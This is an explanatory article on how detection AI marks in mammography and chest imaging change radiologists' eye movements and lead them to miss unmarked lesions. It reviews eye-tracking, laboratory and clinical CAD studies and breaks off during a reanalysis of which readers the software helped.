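# How AI detection marks change visual search, and why unmarked lesions get missed

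## How does a reader search a medical image, and what does a detection AI add?

Detection AI is software that marks suspected abnormalities in a medical image or video, usually with a circle, box or outline. Radiologists use it on mammograms, chest X-rays and CT scans, and endoscopists use it to find polyps during colonoscopy. An older generation of this software is called computer-aided detection, or CAD. All of these programs miss some real abnormalities, called unmarked lesions, which the reader has to find without help. Researchers have worried for decades that a reader who expects marks may search less well than one who never had them.

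### One mammogram, without AI

A radiologist who opens a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms, expects to find no cancer, because about three to five in every thousand women screened have it.

A radiologist can sense that something is wrong with an image before she moves her eyes, without knowing where the problem is. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews experiments in which radiologists saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second and still classified about 70% of them correctly. Other radiologists saw mammograms for as little as a quarter of a second and told normal from abnormal at better than chance, but could only guess when asked to mark the suspicious place on an outline of the breast. They beat chance even with images of the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one.

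To find out where, she has to move her eyes. They jump from place to place and take in detail during the pauses, or fixations, which each last roughly a quarter to a third of a second. In *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 17 readers, most of them radiologists or radiologists in training, as they viewed 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a cancerous mass. The average jump spanned 3.9 degrees of visual angle, where one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.

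The useful field of view is the region around each fixation in which a reader can detect a lesion. Its size depends on what she is looking for and what surrounds it. She may notice a large bright mass from many degrees away, but a faint one in dense tissue only when she looks almost straight at it. For small nodules on chest X-rays, one early experiment estimated an effective radius of 3.5 degrees, and another found that detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the fixation.

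A reader can still miss a lesion inside that region, because her eyes can pass close to it without her examining it. Wolfe and colleagues found that when a reader's eyes rested two degrees from a mass, the next eye movement went to it about 30% of the time. Even on trials where the reader went on to find the mass, one of the next three movements from two to three degrees away reached it only about 60% of the time. The researchers compare this to picking fruit, where a person takes some of the apples from a tree and walks on to the next.

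A reader eventually has to stop searching, and looking everywhere would be wasteful. Wu and Wolfe give the example of searching the kitchen floor for a pepper grinder. Experts look at less of an image than novices do. In one CT study, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung, and that portion contained 75% of the nodules. But a reader has no reliable memory of where she has looked to help her decide when to stop. In an experiment with photographs of ordinary scenes, people looked for three seconds and then clicked on the twelve places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else had looked. A reader might well not notice if her search became narrower.

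Readers in the mammogram experiment looked at about as much of the image when they missed a mass as when they correctly called a breast normal, so they apparently didn't miss masses because they stopped too soon. This is a useful baseline for reading without AI, but it is imperfect because three quarters of the images contained cancer (people miss more targets when targets are rare) and each trial ended at the reader's first click.

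### What an eye tracker measures

An eye tracker is usually a small device below or in front of the screen. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 2025) describes one with two infrared lights and a camera. The camera records the reflections from the reader's eyes, and a computer uses them to work out where on the screen the reader is looking. Researchers group these positions into fixations. The dwell time in a region, such as a lesion, is the total time of all fixations there.

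To calculate coverage, the researcher draws a circle around every fixation and reports the share of the image that falls inside at least one circle. The eye tracker gives the centres of the circles, but their radius is an assumption based on an estimate of the useful field of view. The mammograms in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment measured 17.3 by 21.3 degrees on the screen, so a single circle with a radius of 5 degrees covers about 21% of the image, and one with a radius of 2 degrees covers about 3%. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) used a radius of 2.5 degrees and found that radiologists reading without AI covered 11.1% of the breast. This does not show that they ignored the other 89%, because the figure depends on the assumed radius.

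Wolfe and colleagues also tried a more realistic field, in which each fixation gives every nearby point some probability of having received attention. If one fixation gives a point a probability of 0.3 and a second gives it 0.2, the combined probability is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. This formula treats fixations as independent, which the researchers concede is probably too simple. Still, the probabilistic field gave the same ordering as the 5-degree and 2-degree fields. Readers covered the least area when they found the mass. They covered more when they missed it or when there was none, and those two amounts were about equal.

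Wu and Wolfe point out that comparisons of coverage are therefore safer than absolute figures, as long as the useful field does not change between the two conditions. It may change when only one condition has marks on the screen, because a reader concentrating on a mark may take in less of what surrounds it.

### Three ways to miss a lesion

In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody sorted the lung nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays by what the readers' eyes had done. In a search error, the eyes never reach the nodule. In a recognition error, they reach it but stay for less than 480 milliseconds. In a decision error, they stay longer, so the reader presumably noticed something but did not report it. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

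The mammogram experiment used the same 480-millisecond cutoff. A mass counted as reached if the reader's eyes landed inside a box around it or within 1.5 degrees of its centre. The split was 34%, 27% and 39%. When the reader missed the mass and did not click on a harmless spot, it was 25%, 25% and 50%.

The classification is attractive for studying AI because it separates two ways marks could do harm. If marks keep a reader from looking at the rest of the image, search errors on unmarked lesions should rise. If she looks at an unmarked lesion but dismisses it because the software has not marked it, decision errors should rise.

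The rule is rough, however, and its cut-off is close to arbitrary. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule as 600 milliseconds within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. In another early experiment, people needed only 300 milliseconds to detect 85% of the nodules they looked at directly. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in searches with several targets, a single cut-off for all abnormalities may be wrong because some take longer to recognise than others.

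The assumed distance from the point of gaze at which a reader can see a lesion matters as much as the dwell time. Wolfe and colleagues show search errors in which the eyes never came within 1.5 degrees of the mass, although fixations around it were so dense that the calculated probability of seeing it was close to 1. Studies also disagree on how many missed lung nodules were never fixated. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, put the share at roughly a third, whereas misses with no dwell time at all were rare in the studies collected in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*.

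The share of each type of error also differs between kinds of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* reviews studies in which decision errors were the most common type on chest X-rays but relatively few on chest CT, and search errors almost disappeared in a simulated flight through the colon. The split for one kind of image therefore doesn't reliably predict the split for another. If researchers apply the rule identically with and without marks, though, it can show whether the mix of errors has changed.

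### What the software does

A detection AI scores each suspicious region of an image and draws a mark around every region whose score reaches a threshold, which the manufacturer usually chooses. The system in Gommers and colleagues' study scored regions from 1 to 100 and used circles for soft-tissue lesions and diamonds for calcifications, which are small calcium deposits.

Raising the threshold puts fewer marks on healthy tissue but can leave more cancers unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave ten British screening readers a program that marked every region with a score of 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), a radiology news site's account of the study, reproduces one healthy woman's mammogram on which the program placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. A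 threshold of 40 would have removed all three, but it would also have removed the mark from any cancer with a score between 10 and 39. In Gommers and colleagues' study, which used a different program with its own scale, one invasive cancer had a top score between 40 and 59, so a threshold of 60 would have left it unmarked. As long as some cancers score lower than some healthy tissue, no threshold can mark every cancer without also marking healthy tissue. An unmarked region may have scored just below the threshold.

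The standard measures of such mistakes are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader or program finds, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) set the marks to 80% on both measures, over 120 chest X-rays with a nodule or mass and 60 without. At those rates, about 24 abnormal images would have had no correct mark and about 12 normal images would have had a false one.

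A drop in sensitivity can mean that a reader has become worse at seeing lesions or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Its measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between diseased and healthy cases in the reader's impression, in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reader needs before reporting something. To calculate both measures, one converts sensitivity and specificity into standard-deviation units of the normal curve. Adding the two values gives d′, and subtracting the sensitivity value from the specificity value and halving the result gives c.

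Suppose our radiologist reads 100 mammograms with cancer and 100 without, in three different states of mind:

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Demands more evidence | 69 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.50 + 1.64 = 2.14 | 0.57 |
| Sees less well | 69 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.50 + 1.28 = 1.78 | 0.39 |

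She detects eleven fewer cancers in both the second and third rows. In the second, she can still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before but has become stricter about whom to recall, so five fewer healthy women are recalled. In the third, there is no such benefit, and part of the loss occurs because she has become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. These two cases look the same in a study that reports only the sensitivity of readers with AI.

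### When the marks appear, and what readers make of them

In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes devices for second-reader use from devices for concurrent reading. In second-reader use, the clinician interprets the image without the marks and then looks again with them. In concurrent reading, the marks are available at any time. An unmarked lesion therefore gets one ordinary search in second-reader use before the marks appear. In concurrent reading it may never get one, and Drew and Williams mention eye-tracking data from their laboratory which suggest that marks draw attention away from the unmarked parts of an image. The benefit of second-reader use depends on the reader doing the first search properly, and a busy reader who knows that the marks are coming could hurry through it.

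Psychologists who study automation distinguish two ways of trusting an aid. Compliance is acting because the aid has given a signal, as when a radiologist recalls a woman because there is a circle on the image. Reliance is taking no action because the aid has given no signal, as when the radiologist moves on because there is no circle. Excessive compliance leads the radiologist to follow a wrong mark and recall a healthy woman, which other readers or further tests can put right. Excessive reliance leads to an omission error, in which the radiologist fails to notice or report a cancer because the software did not mark it. The cancer may then stay hidden until the woman has symptoms.

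A reader who misses an unmarked lesion has not necessarily made an omission error, because some lesions are hard and she might have missed it without the software too. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, images that took longer to read were also read less accurately (a correlation of −0.82 between reading time and accuracy), but a reader's speed had almost no relation to her accuracy. Comparing marked lesions with unmarked ones therefore proves little, because the unmarked ones may be harder for everybody. A fair comparison uses the same lesions, read with and without the software by the same people or by comparable groups.

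The FDA requires makers of many of these devices to show that readers perform better with them, but readers can improve overall while missing more unmarked lesions. Imagine 100 cancers, of which the software marks 80. Alone, a radiologist finds 60 of those 80 and 15 of the other 20, for a total of 75. With the marks she finds 74 and 9, for a total of 83. The device passes because she finds more cancers overall, but she now misses 11 of the 20 unmarked cancers instead of 5. The FDA also advises manufacturers against choosing test cases based on how the device performs on them. This is sensible for measuring average benefit but tends to leave few unmarked lesions to study. Taib and colleagues instead chose cases this way, and the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in their set of 60 cases. Their design suits the main question for the rest of the evidence, which is whether readers do worse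 on unmarked lesions than they would with no AI.

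## Do people miss more targets when a detection aid leaves them unmarked?

In the most direct laboratory test, people missed 19% of targets when they searched without an aid and 44% of the targets that an aid had left unmarked. Laboratory experiments use simpler targets in place of lesions and untrained volunteers, usually students, in place of radiologists. This lets researchers choose which targets the aid leaves unmarked, so that they aren't just the hard ones, and give people the same task without an aid.

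### A T among Ls

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, ran two experiments with 47 people in total, none of whom had medical training. Participants searched for a T among Ls in visual noise, a random texture that made the letters hard to see. A simulated aid marked 75% of the Ts and, by mistake, 10% of the Ls.

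In the first experiment, people without the aid found 81% of the Ts. People with the aid found 97% of the marked Ts but only 56% of the unmarked ones. They still found more Ts overall, about 87%, because the aid marked three quarters of them (0.75 × 97 + 0.25 × 56).

By the same arithmetic, if people had still found 97% of marked targets and 56% of unmarked ones with a weaker aid, any aid that marked fewer than about 61% of the targets would have left them worse off than no aid. Real programs have come close to that figure. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites estimates of CAD's accuracy on breast cancers that range from 57% to 85%, depending on the type of cancer. People would probably rely less on an aid they often saw fail, though, so the true break-even point may be lower than 61%.

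The eye tracker showed where the extra misses came from. People with the aid were more likely never to fixate an unmarked T at all, so many of the extra misses were search errors. Yet they took as long to respond as people without the aid, which suggests that they did not simply stop sooner. (Other researchers have tested whether wrong marks can make people quit a search early, for example in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*.)

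Coverage fell only slightly, from 42.4% of the image without the aid to 40.5% with it, and the difference vanished when the researchers assumed a wider field of view around each fixation. A fall of two percentage points cannot account for a fall of 25 points in sensitivity if an unmarked T is equally likely to be anywhere. But total coverage includes the area around the marks, so a person who spends more fixations there and fewer elsewhere could cover almost as much of the image while searching the unmarked parts less well. That would also fit the unchanged response times, although total coverage alone cannot confirm it.

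### When the letters were easy to find

In the second experiment, the letters were easy to find but hard to identify, so the aid gave information about what a letter was instead of where to look. People found about as many unmarked Ts as they did without the aid, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that marks cause misses by changing where people look. When a target is hard to find, people have to search the image for it, and a mark draws their eyes elsewhere. When every candidate is visible from the start, they look at the unmarked ones anyway. The coverage results indirectly support this. People with the aid also covered less of the image in the second experiment, but this didn't measurably hurt their performance, presumably because they no longer needed to cover the image to notice the letters.

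If this is right, detection AI should cause the most trouble with lesions that are hard to notice, and much less with lesions that are easy to notice but hard to judge. However, the aid did not improve people's performance at all in the second experiment, so they may have ignored it, in which case it could not have made them miss anything. The experiment does not show whether relying on the aid was harmless in that task or whether nobody relied on it.

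### Rare targets

Half of the displays in these experiments contained a T, but cancer is rare in screening, and rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of targets. In one laboratory search, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) again used volunteers and an artificial task modelled on screening mammography, and found that marks reduced detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare. An experiment in which half of the images contain a target will therefore tend to understate the loss in screening, where almost none do.

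In *Low prevalence search for cancers in mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017), volunteers trained to look for rare cancers in real mammograms were also more likely to miss a cancer when the aid failed to mark it than when they searched without an aid.

### Marks that show how strong the evidence is

An ordinary mark is either present or absent, so the reader cannot tell how close an unmarked region came to the threshold. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, who ran the T and L experiments, later tried graded marks, which show the strength of the aid's evidence.

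Fifteen volunteers looked at displays of six patches of coloured dots. A target patch had slightly redder dots than the others. The volunteers clicked on the patch that looked most like a target and rated their confidence on a six-step scale. The simulated aid used a hidden signal that was as informative as the visible colour (d′ was 2.5 for both) but independent of it, so a person who combined the two could do better than with either alone. The binary version of the aid drew a ring around any patch whose hidden signal passed a threshold, which marked 90% of targets and 10% of the other patches. The graded version drew a ring around every patch, in a colour that ranged from grey for an unlikely target to turquoise for a likely one.

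Suppose a target's hidden signal falls just below the threshold and its dots look fairly red. With binary marks, a person sees no ring around it, just as she would if the aid had no evidence at all. With graded marks, she sees a fairly turquoise ring, which together with the red dots may persuade her that it is a target.

Graded marks modestly improved accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a person gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen display with a target than to one without. In a follow-up with 12 volunteers, graded marks clearly beat a binary aid that marked 95% of targets and 20% of other patches. Their advantage over a stricter binary aid, which marked 80% of targets and 5% of other patches, could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The results were similar whether targets appeared on 50% or 10% of displays. People missed a larger share of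 targets when targets were rare, whichever aid they used, and graded marks did not reduce this effect.

In a third experiment, the researchers graded only the patches that passed the threshold and left the rest unmarked, as a binary aid does. People were again more accurate than with binary marks, and not significantly less accurate than when every patch was graded. So at least part of the benefit comes from knowing how far to trust a mark, which doesn't directly help people find unmarked targets. The researchers reported overall accuracy, but not how often people found the targets below the threshold. Graded marks may be a better way to use an aid, but these experiments don't establish that they help people find more of the targets a binary aid would leave unmarked.

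### Marks on request

Another approach is to hide the marks until the reader asks for them, so that they don't draw her eyes away while she searches. With these interactive marks, she clicks on a spot that looks suspicious, and the software shows whether it has a finding there and its confidence level.

Drew and colleagues also tested this version and found no loss on unmarked targets compared with searching without an aid. Their volunteers could earn points for good performance, which probably encouraged them to use the aid. The researchers compared each kind of aid with no aid but not with each other, so the result does not show which would help people find more targets overall.

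Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, tracked the eyes of 42 volunteers (44 according to the abstract) as they searched for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in computer-generated images resembling breast tissue. A cluster was present in 40% of the images. The volunteers searched half of the images unaided and half with interactive marks, which were available for 90% of the clusters and, on average, for two harmless spots per image. Coverage was 65.1% without the aid and 66.0% with it, and sensitivity was 67.3% without the aid and 65.7% with it. Neither difference was significant.

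Volunteers typically asked about only 15 of the 36 clusters that had a mark available. They usually accepted the marks they uncovered. The median volunteer reported 93% of the true ones, but also 71% of the false ones. An interactive mark appears only where the reader already suspects something. It therefore doesn't lure her eyes away, but it also can't correct a search error by leading them to a lesion she hasn't noticed.

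The experiment is also a weak test of how often people miss unmarked targets. Only four of the forty clusters in each set had no mark available, and the published sensitivity combines them with the rest.

In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues added a score from 1 to 10 below the image, showing how likely it was to contain a cluster. The volunteers therefore saw an overall verdict before they asked about anything. They spent over 10% longer on images with scores above 5 and at least 5% less time on images with scores below 4. A low score is not quite the same as an absence of marks, but it seems to have shortened the search, as people fear an absence of marks will. We don't know whether the volunteers also missed more clusters in those images, because the researchers gave each score from 1 to 7 to only one image with a cluster.

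### Searching first and seeing the marks afterwards

Second-reader use helps protect against missing unmarked lesions only if the reader searches the image carefully before seeing the marks. But in an earlier eye-tracking experiment, people who knew that marks would follow covered less of the image on their first search than people with no aid.

Psychologists at the University of Warwick compared ways of showing the marks in two experiments, each with 20 volunteers. Most volunteers were about 19, and none had training in reading mammograms. The researchers inserted cancers into real mammograms of healthy breasts and showed each volunteer 1,000 images per condition, of which 100 contained a cancer. The aid marked 60 of these cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 of the cancer images and left the other 20 unmarked. It also marked a random spot on a quarter of the healthy images. Volunteers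 pressed one of two keys to indicate whether they thought an image contained a cancer.

In the baseline condition of both experiments, the marks appeared together with the image. In the first experiment, the alternative was to answer without the marks and then choose whether to see them. In the second, the volunteers answered without the marks, always saw them afterwards, and then answered again.

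| Alternative | Cancers missed with marks from the start | Cancers missed with the alternative | False alarms | Cancers on images with no mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks afterwards, if wanted | 26% | 32% | 30% with marks from the start, 17% with the alternative | No significant difference |
| Marks always shown afterwards | 29% | 21% | No significant difference | No significant difference |

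When the volunteers could choose whether to see the marks, they looked at them on only 34% of images, and hardly more often when there was a cancer than when there was none. An optional aid seems to help little when people mostly don't use it.

Showing the marks to everybody after a first answer worked best, and the researchers recommend it as the default in clinics. But nearly all of the gain came from images on which the aid had marked the wrong place. For cancers on images without any mark, showing marks later instead of at the start made no significant difference. People missed more of the correctly marked cancers when the marks came later (11%, up from 6%), perhaps because those who had already answered "no cancer" were reluctant to change their minds.

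The gain on wrongly marked images has two possible explanations. The volunteers may have found the cancer in their own search, before a misleading mark could distract them, and kept their answer. Or some may have missed the cancer, then seen a mark on healthy tissue and changed their answer to "cancer", which counted as a correct detection because they did not have to point to the cancer. The second look lasted about half a second on average, against 1.25 seconds for the first, so they had little time to search the image again. The researchers think that people probably trusted the aid to have found something they had missed. In a clinic, a lucky detection like this might still help the patient, because she would come back for further tests, but it is not evidence that the reader searched better.

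Neither experiment included a condition without an aid, so the results show which ways of displaying marks work better, but not whether people using the best one find as many targets as they would alone. For the same reason, the results don't refute the earlier finding that people search less thoroughly when they know marks are coming.

### Warning people about the aid

Warning people that an aid makes mistakes might help if they rely on it too much. Kunar and Watson tested this with the same kind of mammogram task, telling some volunteers beforehand that the aid was useful and others that it could lead them to miss a cancer. A mild version of this message made no difference. A stronger version, which explicitly told volunteers whether to use or ignore the aid, reduced false alarms and the number of masses they missed when the aid marked the wrong place. They still benefited from correct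 marks.

That result came when half of the images contained a mass. At 10%, which is closer to screening, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses.

Telling people how accurate the aid is may backfire. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* tested volunteers on 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer, and varied both the aid's accuracy and whether the volunteers knew it. Those who knew made worse decisions. The wording of the aid's output also affected how well people detected rare cancers in *The message matters*, where the aid gave a verdict on the whole image instead of marking a spot.

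### How far students can stand in for radiologists

Psychologists defend these experiments by arguing that experts and novices search with the same visual system. Experts know better where to look and what a lesion looks like, but their attention has the same limits. The prevalence effect is a good precedent for this argument, because researchers studied it in volunteers and later confirmed it in radiologists, airport screeners and the laboratory specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer.

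The tasks differ from clinical practice more than the participants do. The Warwick volunteers practised on 12 mammograms with cancers and then looked for copies of the same four cancers throughout the experiment. The researchers placed each copy where anyone who looked straight at it would clearly recognise it. A volunteer who found a cancer therefore had little left to judge, as in the first of the T and L experiments. Radiologists, by contrast, often look at a cancer and dismiss it. If marks mainly make people worse at finding targets, and not at judging them, tasks like these will exaggerate the harm to a radiologist's reading.

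Motivation is another problem. In the first Warwick experiment, the researchers discarded 14% of the data, nearly all of it because people had responded within a fifth of a second, which is too fast for any real search. They had to remind the next group to take their time. People rushing like this might rely on the marks just to get through a thousand images, although a radiologist at the end of a long list may behave similarly.

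The simulated aids also made their mistakes at random, which makes the comparison between marked and unmarked targets fair. Real software tends instead to leave faint lesions unmarked, and a reader working alone would miss many of those too. A missing mark can therefore reduce detection less for these lesions than for the easy targets that a simulated aid skips.

Other differences suggest that laboratory experiments underestimate the loss. Cancers appeared in 10% of the images in the Warwick experiments, and clusters in 40% of Du-Crow and colleagues' images. Both shares are far higher than in screening, and Drew and colleagues found a larger loss when targets were rarer. The volunteers also used an aid for a few hours at most, while a radiologist may use one for years. Over that time she could learn which lesions it tends to leave unmarked, or get used to its being right.

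## Did radiologists miss more unmarked cancers with older marking software?

Most researchers who looked for an increase in missed unmarked cancers found one, of about 4 to 25 percentage points. Their studies date from 2001 to 2013 and used CAD programs that came before deep learning. In the British studies, readers examined films on a light box and saw the marks on a separate paper printout. These studies used the ImageChecker, which placed about two marks on each woman's mammograms, most of them on healthy tissue. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) quotes labelling in which the manufacturer, R2, claimed that proper use would not raise the risk of missing a lesion above that of ordinary screening.

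### Changing how accurate the marks were

In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001), seven radiologists read digitised mammograms from 120 cases, which contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of tiny calcium deposits. They read the mammograms without marks and under four marking conditions, in which the software marked either 90% or 50% of the lesions and placed an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks on each image. The software left about 10 of the 95 lesions unmarked at the 90% setting and about 48 at the 50% setting.

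The radiologists did better with the most accurate marks than with none. As the marks got less accurate, the radiologists performed worse and missed more lesions outside the marked areas. False marks mattered more for finding masses, while missing marks mattered more for finding calcium deposits.

The same seven people read in every mode, so differences in skill cannot explain this. However, the 50% setting leaves about 38 more lesions unmarked than the 90% setting, so comparing the two settings means comparing different sets of unmarked lesions. Changing only the number of false marks avoids this problem.

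Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, tested one radiologist under the same settings, who disregarded the marked regions and reported only suspicious spots outside them. The radiologist found 76% of the lesions when there were no marks, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked lesions when there were marks elsewhere. The 76% covers all the lesions, and the ones the software skipped may have been harder to find. But the radiologist also found fewer unmarked lesions with 2 false marks per image than with 0.5, and difficulty can't explain that if the same lesions lacked marks both times. Trust in the software can't explain it either, since the radiologist was ignoring the marked regions. The extra marks were probably a distraction. The study tested only one person, though, who read in a way that nobody would in a clinic.

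### A test set full of cancers the software had missed

In the British trial, Paul Taylor of University College London and his colleagues asked 50 readers to examine mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Thirty of the readers were radiologists, and the rest were specially trained radiographers and breast clinicians. All 50 read every case both with and without the ImageChecker, at least a week apart. On average, the marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it misses one.

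Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 with cancer. The software had missed 20 of the cancers. Eleven were on mammograms with marks only in the wrong place, and nine were on mammograms with no marks. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with the software's output. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial.

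This result could have come from the missing marks or from unusually hard cases, so the researchers added an unplanned comparison group. They asked 19 other readers to read the same set without the software.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions without the software | Correct decisions with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere | 11 | 66% | 53% |
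| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, at least one mark | 12 | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 88% | 94% |

Across all 20 unmarked cancers, readers with the software recalled about 39% of the women, and readers without it recalled about 57%. The gap was widest on mammograms with no marks. Distraction by marks, which occurred in the experiments with Ts and Ls, cannot explain the gap on those mammograms.

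The readers more likely took a blank printout as reassurance. In the trial, each set of 60 cases had included 6 to 11 healthy cases without any marks and only one or two such cases with cancer, so a reader who learned that no marks meant no cancer would usually have been right. In the new set, 9 of the 27 cases without marks had cancer, and nobody had warned the readers. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

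Readers with the software also correctly cleared more of the healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, so some of the lost sensitivity could reflect a stricter decision criterion. For cases without marks, the percentages in the table give a d′ of about 1.07 without the software and 0.75 with it, while the criterion rises from 0.64 to 1.18. If readers had only become stricter, by enough to clear 94% of the healthy women instead of 88%, they would still have recalled about 32% of the women with cancer. They recalled 21%. So a little over half of the 25-point loss looks like greater strictness, and the rest looks like a weaker ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. This split is approximate because the calculation pools all the readers and includes only nine cancers.

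### Were the unmarked cancers simply hard?

Many of the unmarked cancers were harder to detect even without the software. Readers who never saw its marks recalled 90% of the women whose cancers it had marked, but only 46% of those whose mammograms had no marks. That gap was 44 points, compared with 60 for readers who used the software, so the software can't explain all 60.

Alberdi and colleagues also showed six senior readers where each cancer was and asked how many of their colleagues would have recalled it. From the answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers, all unmarked, were probably invisible on a mammogram. When they left these out, readers with the software still did worse than readers without it, both on cancers with no marks (33% against 54%) and on cancers with marks only elsewhere (55% against 67%). Both differences were statistically significant, but the first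 was based on only five cancers.

A more serious objection is that the two groups were different people. The researchers recruited the second group after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The group without the software also did 9 points better on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but if it reflects a general difference between the groups, the loss specific to unmarked cancers shrinks from 25 points to about 16. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. If radiologists are better readers, this would have favoured the software group, and the true loss would be larger.

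Critics of such studies also object to the mix of cases, because half of the women in this set had cancer and the software had missed two thirds of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues reply that both groups read the same cases, so the high share of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The share could still affect the size of the difference, and laboratory results on rare targets suggest a larger loss in real screening. The readers didn't know how often the software was failing, but radiologists in a clinic also don't know when it has missed a cancer. Clinical radiologists would see far fewer cancers that the software had missed, however, so even a large percentage loss could mean few additional missed cancers. Evidence from routine screening did not settle the matter, and Lehman et al. describe the findings on CAD's benefits and harms as inconsistent.

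### The same readers with and without the software

Stephen Taplin and colleagues avoided the objection about different groups by comparing radiologists with themselves. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* describes how 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. The mammograms included those of 114 women who developed breast cancer within a year.

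Among these women, the radiologists identified 82.7% of the marked cancers without CAD and 83.1% with it. They identified 37.4% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it. Overall, they identified 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it, which implies that the software left roughly two fifths of the cancers unmarked. Because each radiologist read the same cancers both ways, the 7-point drop for unmarked cancers can't be due to harder cases or weaker readers. The drop is much smaller than the 18-point difference across all the unmarked cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' set.

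Another weakness of all these figures is that they count whole cases, so recalling a woman with cancer for the wrong spot counts as a success. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, checked how often this happens using the paper forms from the British trial. Readers had drawn the position of each spot they noted on a diagram and rated how suspicious it looked.

Alberdi and colleagues left out one cancer whose paperwork was lost and focused on the 45 that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert radiologist had located 82 lesions in these cases. The software had marked 48 of them correctly, given one the wrong type of mark and left 33 unmarked. About 13.5% of the recalls were for the wrong spot, 196 with the software and 196 without it, so the marks did not make such recalls more common overall.

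Lucky recalls may have distorted the 2004 results in either direction. As in the Warwick experiments, false marks may have led to some lucky recalls, which would hide part of the loss. Some of the successes without the software may also have been luck. No reader with the software recalled either of two cancers that the senior readers thought hardly anyone would spot, but six readers without it recalled one and four recalled the other. Some of those ten recalls may have been due to a worry about another part of the breast.

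The forms also let the researchers measure detection lesion by lesion for the same readers. With the software, readers rated correctly marked lesions as suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often, and the other 34 lesions 3.7 points less often. Weighted by the number of lesions in each group, these changes nearly cancel out, leaving a fall of 0.4 points. Readers could therefore have responded to the marks even though the trial found no average effect. The 3.7-point fall was far smaller than the one in the 2004 experiment.

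False marks influenced readers more than correct ones did. False marks made readers 4.9 points more likely to call healthy tissue suspicious, while correct marks made them 2.8 points more likely to call cancerous lesions suspicious, when the researchers counted all the marks in these cases.

### Readers who gained and readers who lost

An average can also hide differences between readers. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the trial's 60 cancers, 15 of which lacked a correct mark, to find out which readers the software helped. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software, and a reader's skill as her unaided sensitivity plus her specificity minus 1. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and one who makes no mistakes scores 1; the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

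The researchers then fitted one regression model to the readings with the software and another to those without it. Each model gave the probability that a reader of a certain skill would recall a woman with a cancer of a certain difficulty. The difference between the two probabilities was the estimated effect of the software for that combination of reader and cancer.

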